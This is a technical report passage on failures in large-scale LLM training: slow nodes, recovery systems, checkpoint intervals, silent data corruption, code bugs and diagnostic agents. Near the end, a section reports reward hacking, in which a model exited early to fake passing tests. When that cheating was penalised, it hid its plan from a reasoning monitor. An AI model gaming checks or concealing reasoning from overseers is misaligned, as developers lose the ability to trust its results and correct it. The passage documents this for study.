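Most of these counts omit fail-slow faults. Deng and colleagues describe a job on 128 machines in which one machine's PCIe connection lost more than a third of its speed. Data backed up in that machine's network card, which signalled other machines to pause, and network throughput fell on all 128. Nothing crashed, but thousands of GPUs ran slowly for 40 minutes while several teams looked for the cause.

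Slow nodes often pass the usual health checks and can go unnoticed for much of a run, according to *Guard* (2026). The GPUs may not be at fault. In one test, correcting a processor setting raised training speed by up to 15% while GPU utilization stayed the same. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs that returned to normal speed once engineers removed the few slow nodes. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs slowed themselves down in the midday heat.

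Two studies have measured how common slow training is, and they disagree about the main cause. In *Falcon* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues examined a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs shared by many jobs. The published version, *Greyhound* (2025), reports slowdowns lasting from under a minute to nearly ten hours, with large jobs taking 1.34 times as long on average. It attributes these slowdowns to competition for shared resources, worn or faulty devices and network congestion. They affected about 59% of large jobs, but as Lin and colleagues point out, the sample contained only 27 large jobs.

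Lin and colleagues had a much larger sample, 3,079 of ByteDance's pretraining jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They took the recorded length of every operation and simulated the same job with all operations of one kind taking equally long. If T is the time with the recorded delays and T₀ the time without them, the slowdown and the share of GPU time wasted are

S = T/T₀, waste = 1 − 1/S

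By this measure, 42.5% of jobs were at least 10% slower than they could have been, and delays wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours in the sample. The delays mostly lasted throughout a job, with nearly every step about equally slow. Larger jobs were not noticeably worse, perhaps because ByteDance's engineers watch and tune them more closely.

Faulty machines were seldom the main cause of the delays. The slowest 3% of workers (a worker is one GPU and the process that controls it) accounted for more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of slow jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

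Uneven division of the work was much more common. Engineers often split a large model into stages, each on its own GPUs, that pass data from one to the next. The last stage also turns the model's output into predictions and measures the loss. In one test, this extra work took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer of the model, so the other stages kept waiting. The last stage caused most of the delay in 39.3% of jobs. Moving layers between stages by hand made the test job 9.9% faster, but the last stage was still the slowest.

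Differences in text length affected another 21.4% of jobs. The computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much of it as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Two groups of GPUs can therefore receive the same number of tokens and finish at very different times.

The disagreement with Wu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Lin and colleagues counted any worker that lagged, whatever the reason, while Wu and colleagues studied slowdowns that come and go. ByteDance's cluster also had dedicated machines, ample network capacity and health checks that removed many bad nodes in advance. Hardware faults and congestion would matter more on a shared cluster with a busier network. When the problem is work divided unevenly between workers, nobody has to replace a part, and an agent could try different ways of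 dividing the model and measure the speed of each.

### Trying to predict failures

If operators could predict a failure, they could move the work to another node before the run stopped. Lablup looked for warning signs in 751 measurements from each node, including temperatures, memory errors, network traffic and the number of active processes. After setting aside irrelevant measurements, it used about 305. All 60 training nodes were doing the same work, so for the ten failures that had a known node and time, its engineers compared the failing node with the other 59.

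No single signal worked for all types of fault. The strongest signals differed even between two NVLink failures on the same node. Deng and colleagues had found a similar pattern at ByteDance. Processor usage was abnormal in 80% of memory errors but in none of the PCIe slowdowns. Network pause signals were abnormal in all of the PCIe slowdowns but in only 8.6% of memory errors.

Many of the signals Lablup found came too late to warn of a failure. In one NVLink failure, the number of interrupts (requests for the processor to handle an event) fell from about 300,000 per half-minute to 100,000 or fewer, but only at the moment the GPU failed. Such a drop could help software find the broken node, but it would not have prevented the run from stopping.

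A GPU that never produced an error code showed a more promising warning sign. Over 55 days, its memory replaced 254 faulty rows with spares, slowly at first and then more than 200 within about a week. The node eventually stopped detecting the GPU, and technicians replaced the GPU. Nvidia advises that operators can ignore errors of this kind because the hardware corrects them, but a sudden rise may still be a sign of wear.

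Ten failures are very few for a search through hundreds of measurements. If each of the 305 measurements set off an alarm at a level that a healthy node reaches 1% of the time, about three would be setting off alarms on any healthy node at any moment. Lablup looked back at known failures and did not test how many false alarms its signals would raise in daily use. It is now training models on combinations of measurements, but its cluster produced only ten usable failures in 55 days. At that rate, collecting a hundred would take about a year and a half. Meta's 32,000-GPU job has a hundred interruptions in about eleven days.

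## How much can software recover without an operator?

To recover from a fault, software has to detect it, find the faulty part, replace it with a spare, reload the last checkpoint and resume training. Scripts can do all of this when a GPU fails with a clear error code. Finding the cause is harder when thousands of GPUs stop at once without an error message, because the fault could be in any of them or in the code they are all running.

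### From the fault to the next training step

When one process hangs, the others wait for its gradients until a timer runs out, which leaves the whole cluster idle for ten minutes to an hour, depending on the settings. Wan and colleagues avoid most of this wait by running a small monitoring program on each of ByteDance's machines. It detects an operating-system crash within 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 and a dead network card within 30.

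Finding the faulty machine can take longer. ByteDance's engineers needed more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to do it by hand, according to figures Wang cites. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPUs are waiting for which. If A is waiting for B and B for C, but C isn't waiting for anything, the trouble is probably at C. They tested the tool by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the right server 97.8% of the time, and in the other cases the server was on a short list of candidates. The engineers chose these faults themselves, so the tool may do worse on faults they didn't think of.

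Restarting gets slower as clusters grow. In tests at Meta, returning all the GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requesting a new set took up to five minutes, though reserving a few spares greatly reduced this. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for an ordinary step. In total, restarting around 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

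Meta stopped restarting the whole run after a failure. Engineers divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs and gave each group a complete copy of the model. When a node fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. The group then copies the current state from healthy GPUs and rejoins. This cut the pause to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. The low figure of 44% therefore resulted from how the software handled failures, and engineers could improve it without making the hardware more reliable.

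### How often to save a checkpoint

A run that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely loses more work in each failure. Suppose each save stops training for a time δ, failures come every M hours on average, and the run saves every T hours. A failure will on average strike halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at

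T = √(2δM)

that is, at the square root of 2 × save time × mean time between failures. Engineers call this the Young/Daly approximation. If a save takes 25 seconds and failures come every 78 hours, as on the Korean cluster that trained Solar Open, the best interval is about 62 minutes. At Llama 3's rate of one failure every 3.1 hours, it is about 12 minutes. The two kinds of loss are equal at the best interval and add up to √(2δ/M), which is 1.3% of the time in the first case and 6.7% in the second.

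Saving at a somewhat wrong interval wastes little training time on a small cluster. In the main part of Solar Open's pretraining, each save took about 18 seconds, and the run saved every 134 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* estimates 56 hours between failures and, from that, a best interval of 45 minutes. The formula gives a loss of 2.2% of training time at the 134-minute interval and 1.3% at the best one.

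Software can measure both δ and M and adjust the interval without a person. Engineers can also shorten the save time, δ. ByteDance's system copies each machine's share of the training state into that machine's memory and another machine's when the network is quiet, so each save delays training by only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. With a save time of 0.02 seconds and Llama 3's failure rate, the formula gives an interval of 21 seconds. ByteDance can save at every step and lose less than 1% of its training speed.

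### How ByteDance's system recovers

Wan and colleagues describe that system, ByteRobust, in more detail than most companies give about their recovery software. Over three months it identified 38,236 explicit failures, which came with an error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs and slowdowns. (The incidents in the paper's table add up to slightly more, 39,687 and 6,096.) These figures count the failures ByteRobust identified, whether or not it fixed them without help.

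ByteRobust tries quick remedies before slower ones. If monitoring points to a particular machine, the software removes it immediately. Otherwise it stops the run and tests the GPUs, then the links inside each machine, then the links between neighbouring machines. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run on the same machines. If the run fails again, the software undoes recent changes to the code.

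The last resort is to replay part of the training on small groups of machines. For example, with 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23, the software first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and finds that the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so two rounds of tests are enough to identify it, provided that it is the only faulty machine and the fault recurs during the replay.

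Simple remedies resolved about 64% of failures in 19 ByteDance jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine based on live monitoring resolved 32.5%, restarting resolved 22.7% and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the replay.

Three features make these remedies quick. One is a pool of warm standby machines, which have already passed their checks, loaded the software and gone into a low-power sleep. ByteRobust decides how many to keep from the failure records. If each of n machines fails on a given day with probability p, it keeps the smallest number k for which

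Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ 0.99

so that the pool is large enough 99% of the time. For 1,024 machines this came to four spares, which is what the formula gives if about one machine in the whole cluster fails per day. In tests, warm standbys made restarts up to 10.9 times faster than putting the whole job back in the queue.

Hot updates change the training code without rebuilding the software environment on every machine. On 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for a full restart through the queue. Urgent fixes go in immediately, while other changes wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, when the run has to stop anyway.

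ByteRobust includes rollback because engineers' changes can also cause failures. During a run that lasts months, engineers keep changing the code to speed up training or add a new stage, and some of their mistakes only appear at full scale. When a run crashes soon after a change, either the machines or the new code could be at fault, so ByteRobust goes back to the old code. If training then works, it attributes the crash to the change, and the engineers look for the mistake while the run continues. The same method would work on changes written by an agent.

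Hangs need a different approach because they leave no error message. ByteRobust records what every process was doing when the run hung and groups the processes that were doing the same thing. Most healthy processes match, so the software finds which part of the model the others share and removes every machine that runs that part. On a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones. In one case, the run resumed after ByteRobust removed six machines, and several days of background testing later showed that two of them had defective GPU cores.

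ByteRobust kept effective training time as high as 97% on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs. It handled 300 incidents across that job and a one-month job of the same size. In 199 of them it removed machines after an explicit failure, and in 24 it removed a whole group of machines after a hang or slowdown. It handled another 26 with rollbacks. The remaining 51 were changes that people had requested, which it applied by hot update.

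The 97% is hard to credit to any one of these features, because there was no similar run without them. Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% for Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, which restarted from checkpoints in the ordinary way. ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average to get past an error from Nvidia's GPU software, but 71 minutes when the training calculations produced invalid numbers. Its tools also occasionally caused problems. For example, one diagnostic program removed a setting that held the GPUs at a fixed speed, which slowed training.

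### When retries keep failing

The cluster that trained Solar Open used a simpler method. When a session failed, Lablup's software waited about ten minutes and started the same job again. *From Detection to Recovery* lists 12 chains of such retries over 73 days. Four got training running again, three of them after a single retry.

Five of the other chains never reached training. In three, the first attempt worked and every later one failed. One of these trained for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. Most of the unsuccessful chains had software or network problems that a restart could not fix. Lablup estimates that the failed chains took up about 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. It must mean 35 hours of the whole cluster, since 480 GPUs use 35 GPU-hours in less than five minutes.

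Lablup's conclusion that automatic retries did 2.7 times better than manual recovery is based on two success rates that measure different things. The 33.3% rate for automatic retries is the share of chains in which any retry worked, and a chain had six attempts on average. The 12.5% rate for manual recovery is the share of single sessions started by hand that reached training, 13 out of 104. If each of six attempts had an independent 12.5% chance, a chain would succeed about 55% of the time. Only four of the 61 individual retries succeeded, or 6.6%.

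This doesn't show that people were better either, because the one chain with 30 failures accounts for about half of all the retries, and people and software may have been dealing with different faults. The retries were clearly more regular. They came about 11 minutes apart at any hour, while the gap before a manual restart ranged from zero to more than seven hours.

This cluster lost more time to downtime than to lost work. The run ended abnormally 23 times and lost 22.6 hours of progress in total. People carried out 17 of the recoveries, with a median downtime of 3.3 hours and a maximum of 53, so the total for those 17 must have been more than 75 hours. Lablup attributes the long downtimes to failures at night and on weekends. The four automatic recoveries had a median of 1.9 hours. Two of them took 9.65 and 3.25 hours, so the other two must have taken about half an hour or less, which is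 roughly how long the cluster needed to load a checkpoint.

Problems outside the job, such as expired GPU licences that kept nodes out of the pool, caused the two slow recoveries. Spare nodes were also scarce because operators used small jobs to keep suspect nodes out of the main run. This was reasonable, but it meant that a cluster with three nominal spares often had none available.

Lablup suggests waiting longer after each failed retry, responding differently to different error codes, and letting the main run push smaller jobs off the spare nodes. These simple rules would have prevented some of the waste. An alert after the third identical failure would probably have helped too, though none of these measures would have renewed a licence.

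### Finding the odd one out

Many methods find a faulty machine by comparing it with its neighbours. Wang's SCOUT, released in August 2026, makes this a general rule. Large runs keep several copies of the model, so most GPUs have counterparts doing the same job on different text. In Llama 3's run, each set of counterparts had 128 GPUs. SCOUT compares the members of a set and flags any that differ from the majority.

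For a hang, the method compares how far each process has got, using a separate CPU program that still works when training is stuck. For a slow GPU or a silent error, it gives every member of the set the same small piece of training work between steps, then compares the times or the results. Wang estimates that replaying one layer of a 50-layer model on three inputs every 20 steps would add about 0.3% to training time.

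SCOUT also checks whether a checkpoint is safe to reload. A silent error may have damaged the model before the last save, so restarting from the newest checkpoint could restore the damage. SCOUT marks a checkpoint as safe only after the comparisons show no errors, and otherwise goes back to an older one.

In tests with injected faults, SCOUT traced all 344 numerical errors of one kind to their source and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. It also passed all 150 tests of hangs and stalled data loading. When Wang corrupted the training state on 16 GPUs, SCOUT rejected the damaged checkpoint every time and restored the previous one exactly. But 16 GPUs is a very small cluster, and Wang simulated the faults in software. The tests don't show how many false alarms SCOUT would raise on 10,000 GPUs, or how much time it would save.

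Voting also can't always identify the faulty member of a set. With only two members, SCOUT can detect that they differ but can't determine which one is wrong. If every member has the same fault, SCOUT finds no difference between them. This can happen when a bug in the training code or a slow storage system affects the whole cluster.

*Leto*, from October 2026, deals with the later steps of recovery and starts from the premise that hardware often remains usable after a process fails. Restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures in the ByteDance jobs, and *Leto* cites a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes could fix 73%. In these cases, reloading a checkpoint and redoing the lost steps is wasteful because the up-to-date model may still be in GPU memory.

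The contents of GPU memory are normally lost when the process that owns it crashes. Leto puts that memory under the control of a separate program so that it survives. A second training process waits on the same GPU with most of its setup done and takes over if the first one fails. Leto also keeps extra data in the machine's ordinary memory that it can use to rebuild damaged parts of the model. If the crash came in the middle of an update, Leto restores the part that was changing and continues from there.

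Leto recovered a 49-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in 19 seconds. A strong existing method took 88 seconds, 35 for setup and loading and 53 for redoing lost work. Across five models, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative for each. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes, it kept effective training time above 95%, compared with 83–85% for the existing method.

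Those results hold only if every failure leaves the hardware usable. For other failures, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints. In one set of tests, it gained 11.3 percentage points of effective training time when all failures left the hardware usable and 3.5 points when a third did, but lost 0.8 points when none did. At ByteDance, where the share was 22.7%, the gain would be around two points. The researchers caused the failures by killing a process, so finding the fault took less than a second. In a real hang, the time saved on reloading may be small compared with the time spent finding the faulty machine.

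### Agents that diagnose incidents

Restarting a run does not explain why it failed, and people still take a long time to find out. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 428 training failures on one company's platform. In 89.9% of them, somebody had to go through the logs by hand. The failures that users escalated took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose.

*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) combines a language model that reads logs with scripted recovery. The model searches the log for the error that caused all the later ones and classifies the cause as hardware, the training framework or the user's code. If the model identifies a GPU fault, a script tests the GPU. If the test confirms the fault, the script isolates the node, brings in another and restarts the job. The model only has to choose among categories that people have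 defined, and the test catches some of its mistakes.

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested automated diagnosis on real incidents from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The dataset contained about 1,300 incidents from the year to March 2024. GPUs caused half of them, and the median incident took 52.5 hours to resolve. Models that read the description and answered in a single attempt did poorly. A system using GPT-4o was right 48.1% of the time and one using o1-preview 62.0%. TSGuard's agents, which could consult records of past incidents and repeatedly propose and test causes, scored 0.854 out of 1 on micro F1, a measure of correct classification. That was 19.8% higher than the GPT-4o system's score in the same comparison, which must therefore have been about 0.71, so the improvement was smaller than the single-attempt results suggest.

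GPT-4o misdiagnosed one network error because it lacked information that Azure's engineers had about the machine's network devices. A job reported that it could not open one of these devices. GPT-4o suggested that the hardware might be broken and recommended a standard test, which does not work inside containers on that type of machine even when nothing is wrong. The real cause was that the job had been set to send training data through the device for control traffic. Today's models are much stronger, but they would still need someone to tell them which device is which, or a way to find out.

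The newer tests mostly cover ordinary online services. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 tasks in which a working application develops a fault under load. The best model passed 64.3% of the time. Some agents misjudged the cause, and others repaired only part of the problem or broke something else. *SREGym* (2026) scores diagnosis and repair separately, which matters because a restart can clear a fault the agent misunderstood. According to *SRE-Marathon* (2026), existing tests use frozen records, a fixed incident or a live system with one fault at a time. On a training cluster, an agent may have to handle several faults at once, and each wrong guess can hold up thousands of GPUs.

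The best evidence from actual training comes from Amazon, where a coding agent uses Plumbline to look for problems in newly released models before teams commit to long runs. The agent narrows a failure down from the whole run to a process, a component and finally a line of code. At each stage it picks the test that needs the fewest resources among those that could prove its current guess wrong. In September and October 2026, it worked through 61 problems with five models and traced 50 of the problems to the code.

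In one case, a run on eight nodes stopped because GPUs were requesting hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The agent reproduced the error on a single node in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between nodes as the cause. It then found an operation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text. The formula it derived from the code exactly matched the sizes of all 16 failed requests. Finding the cause took half an hour of one node's time.

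This worked because the fault depended on the length of the text and could appear on one node. The slow data loading on the Korean cluster, which only appeared on 60 nodes, would have been much harder to diagnose. Amazon's agent also had a human reviewer who approved its plans, decided on critical changes and confirmed every problem, and a second agent that rebuilt each finding from the raw records. Wen and colleagues want to automate the process fully, but their figures don't show how often the agent would have gone wrong without the reviewer. Their results and Claude's diagnosis of the crashing jobs at Anthropic do show that agents can already find causes that no script was written to check for.

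### Which faults still need a diagnosis

Scripts handle a fault well when it makes one machine different from the others, because they can remove that machine without diagnosing the fault. They also work well when a restart clears the fault or when they can restore the previous code. Dead GPUs, bad memory, brief network failures and many faulty updates meet one of these conditions, and together they cause most interruptions on large clusters. A company that can afford spare machines has little need for an operator to handle these faults.

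The harder faults affect every machine alike or lie outside the run. Restarting the run or replacing machines does not fix an expired licence, an overloaded storage system or a bug that has been in the code from the start. Someone has to form a hypothesis about the cause and test it. Engineers can then add a rule for handling the fault, so it should need less attention next time, but each new generation of chips and each change to the code brings faults that no existing rule covers.

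Agents can take over a growing part of this work if they have the logs, some machines to experiment on and permission to make changes. At present, getting that permission may be harder than diagnosing the failure. An agent that wrongly removes a machine wastes a spare, but one that changes the training code halfway through a run can damage the model without stopping the run.

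## What goes wrong when nothing crashes?

Recovery software reacts when a process stops, hangs or slows down, but a silent error causes none of these. The chips stay busy and checkpoints are saved on time, but the model is worse than it should be. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that the management software on the Korean cluster that trained Solar Open left the training code to handle problems such as a diverging loss.

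Silent errors make up a large share of software faults. In a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, cited by Wen and colleagues, 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. Of the 61 problems that Amazon's agent found with Plumbline, 32 were silent. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. The collection probably leaves out some of the most obscure errors, because their causes were never found.

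### Loss spikes

The loss normally falls slowly, with small ups and downs. A loss spike is a sudden rise. Some spikes fade within a few steps, while others get so bad that engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Loss spikes disrupted the training of some early large models. OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, went through 17 loss explosions and at least three changes of training method, according to a slide by Jiang and colleagues. Meta's engineers typically returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Returning to a checkpoint discards work, and a lower rate can slow later learning.

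Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from the same year, had about 20 spikes. Each time, engineers restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not come back. They then trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint and saw no spike. The *PaLM* paper concludes that spikes result from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model. Filtering out bad text beforehand would therefore not have helped.

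A script could easily go back 100 steps and skip some data when the loss jumps. It is harder to know when that is the right response, because a bug, a poor setting or a faulty chip can also cause the jump. In Solar Open's training, the gradients became unstable because each batch contained too many tokens, and skipping data would not have fixed that. Wan and colleagues traced four cases in which large ByteDance jobs began to produce invalid numbers, three to the infrastructure and one to the user's code.

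The format chips use to store numbers can also cause spikes. Shorter formats make training faster but cover a smaller range or keep fewer digits. The 16-bit format float16 cannot hold a value above 65,504, so larger intermediate results overflow. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers about the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits. The developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had repeated loss explosions with float16. They largely fixed this by switching to bfloat16 and limiting the size of the gradients.

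Eight-bit formats can represent even fewer values, and the problems they cause can appear very late in training. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (2024), Intel researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format and saw it become unstable after about 200 billion tokens. One part of the model multiplies two signals. Over a long run, the weights that produce those signals became more alike, so the product increasingly behaved like a square and its largest values no longer fitted the format. Earlier tests of 8-bit training had been too short to show this.

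### Wrong answers from a faulty chip

A defective GPU can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory does not catch it, because the error occurs in the circuits that do the arithmetic. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figure that silent data corruption accounted for about 1.4% of failures in Llama 3's training, or roughly six in 54 days. Google has reported an event every week or two in its own clusters. Neither figure includes undetected cases.

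Engineers at ByteDance once ran the same job ten times from one checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two. It spiked again in at least four of the later runs, but at different steps. A coding error would usually have caused a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They halted training and took the affected nodes offline to find the defective GPU.

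Engineers are usually slow to suspect the hardware. Faults of this kind are rare and look like bugs or numerical instability, so people often spend days or weeks on the software first. In another ByteDance case, a wrong count caused an error several operations later, in a correct line of code. In one incident, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines.

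Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that their faults were very specific. One GPU made mistakes in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but not in the five other formats they tried. Another went wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy chips. A test before installation would have missed most of these GPUs, since only 25% of the faults appeared at that stage and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

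Standard stress tests use generic calculations, so they often miss a fault that needs particular data. On ByteDance's confirmed cases, Nvidia's diagnostic tools caught 30% and a common stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20%. Replaying the original training work is more reliable, but it can take a very long time. If the fault appears in a share p of replays, the chance that n replays all miss it is

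(1 − p)ⁿ

If each replay has a probability p of showing the fault, an engineer needs about 3/p replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. That is 300 replays if p is 1% and 30,000 if p is 0.01%. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using ordinary replay methods to find one GPU with a 0.01% failure rate would take about as much computing as three complete training runs. Some of their GPUs had far lower failure rates.

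The damage to the model is harder to measure. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can stay much the same while the weights drift away from those of a healthy run. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training job by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. This makes corruption difficult to detect, but it also suggests that training tolerates a good deal of it, so many unnoticed errors may do little harm.

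The effect of a fault seems to depend on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors were especially persistent in the queries and keys, two sets of numbers that a model compares to decide how tokens relate to one another. Their method recomputes that part, monitors another and rescales the gradients, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious parameter updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. Both teams worked with models of 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, so their methods still need to be tested at the scale where corruption is most frequent.

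### How ByteDance finds the faulty GPU

ByteDance's SDCHunter method requires deterministic training. Two healthy groups of GPUs that start from the same checkpoint and read the same text should then produce results that are identical to the last bit. Ordinary training isn't deterministic, because computers round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. The order can change whenever the network reroutes traffic. ByteDance's engineers fixed the order of the calculations and the messages, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

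When the loss behaves strangely, SDCHunter splits the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. It then compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If one group's fingerprints differ from the rest, the software removes that group's machines and training resumes from a verified checkpoint, all within about an hour. A slower comparison of every layer then identifies the faulty GPU in less than another hour while the main run continues; the same work used to take days.

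By the time the paper appeared, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. In the comparison on real cases, it found every GPU confirmed to be defective, but that comparison could not include defective GPUs that every method had missed. In a more informative test with deliberately injected errors, SDCHunter caught 91% of them, after three steps on average, and slowed training by 3.9%. Watching the loss caught 16%, after 127 steps.

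This removes much of the human work from diagnosis. But ByteDance runs the comparison only after detecting an anomaly, so corruption that leaves the loss looking normal would not trigger it.

### Bugs in the training code

BLOOM's most serious known bug had no visible effect on the loss. Hugging Face trained the 176-billion-parameter model on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each one. These copies should have stayed identical. Because of the bug, the optimizer limited the size of the gradients on only the first GPU, and the copies slowly diverged.

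The developers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating a different error. Without that luck, they might have found it only when they put the pieces together into a finished model. Jiang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the repair, from four days to twelve. They also reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging its mismatched copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000, so the harm grew as training continued with the bug.

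Hugging Face had a related problem in 2025 with SmolLM3, the 3-billion-parameter model whose training it restarted after a trillion tokens. A model's weights start as random numbers. Each GPU held a different slice of the layers and should have generated its own numbers, but all of them used the same random seed, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), so the slices started out identical. The model still learned, but less well than a model of its size should have.

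The loss curve looked healthy, but the team caught the bug by comparing the run's progress with that of its smaller predecessor, SmolLM2. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* credits this comparison with saving the run. The team fixed the bug by adding each GPU's number to the seed, but this could not repair the model already in training. The finished model trained on 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), so the abandoned attempt added about 9% to the cost of pretraining.

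In a 2025 video about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, the company's engineers described voting on the likely cause of several open problems with different symptoms. The correct answer, a bug in PyTorch's summation function on a code path that most users never reach, got the fewest votes. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made set of notes on the video, quotes an engineer saying that one fix resolved all the problems. The engineers also described a fault that was easy to dismiss because it occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps.

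The same engineers said that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. They thought that retraining GPT-4, the previous model, would by then need only about five to ten people. These were offhand estimates, but they suggest that much of the labour goes into solving problems that first appear at a new scale, and that a few people can repeat the run once those problems are solved.

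Today's agents seem suited to several of the GPT-4.5 problems. An agent can read every code path without first guessing which one matters, and it can keep looking after checking the popular explanations. But it would still have needed someone willing to pursue a fault that seemed negligible.

### When the model learns to satisfy the scorer

In reinforcement learning, engineers watch the score, which should go up. It also goes up if the model finds a way to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The run is then strengthening the wrong behaviour, even though no chip has failed and the training code is working as written.

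OpenAI described such a run in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). The model had to write code that passed a set of tests. It discovered that it could end the program before the tests ran, with a signal that meant success. The trick worked in many RL environments, and the model came to use it in nearly all of them. OpenAI found it by having another model read the trained model's written reasoning, where the plan to cheat was often explicit.

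Fixing the faulty check stops that trick. Punishing the model for writing about cheating is riskier. When OpenAI tried it, the model often kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning, so the monitor flagged fewer problems.

Scripted checks can catch known tricks, and a monitoring model can flag new ones among millions of attempts. But neither these methods nor the score can always distinguish a clever solution from an exploit, so someone has to define what the task was meant to measure. Faulty checks are also a problem in tasks that developers buy from outside firms. If a flaw goes unnoticed, weeks of training may reinforce the behavior it rewards, and the developers may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the stage with corrected tasks.

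### Checks below the level of the loss

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that looks for broken rules inside the training process. For BLOOM, the relevant rule is that copies of the same layer must stay identical. People could write such rules by hand, but the software changes too quickly for them to keep up.

TrainCheck learns its rules from programs that already work, by recording which functions they call and how the model and optimizer change. It then proposes rules from a set of templates, discards those that the records contradict and works out when the others apply. During a new run, it checks a selection of the rules after each relevant event. It compares fingerprints of the weights, which takes much less time than storing the weights.

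The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the cause. It would have flagged BLOOM's bug on the third step of their small reproduction. Methods that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradients found only two of the 20. TrainCheck also helped find six bugs that nobody had diagnosed.

Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one stopped training too early because of a wrong step count, and the other corrupted a checkpoint while it was being saved. Both occurred in parts of the program that TrainCheck does not observe. It also cannot inspect compiled code or the low-level GPU programs that large runs rely on heavily. Because it stores only fingerprints, it can detect that two sets of weights differ but not whether their values are becoming dangerously large. It could therefore miss a late failure of an 8-bit format.

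On programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar examples. The rate rose with fewer examples, and an unsuitable example could produce many false warnings. In one diagnosis, 48 of 100 reported violations were irrelevant, though a person could dismiss most of them quickly. The checks usually slowed realistic training programs by less than 2%. But the tests ran on at most eight GPUs, and a cluster with thousands would produce far more records to compare.

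Amazon's Plumbline tests each part of the training process separately. To check that a model has loaded correctly, it first fills every parameter with an invalid number, so any that the loading code skips will stand out. To check the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, after which the weights should be exactly the same as before. It also compares the gradients g from one training step with those of a trusted version of the model, g_ref:

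s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Some difference is normal because of rounding, so Plumbline measures s between two identical runs and between a high-precision and a low-precision version of the reference. A part of the model fails if its s is more than four times the larger of these two values. The agent chooses which checks to run but cannot change the rule for passing.

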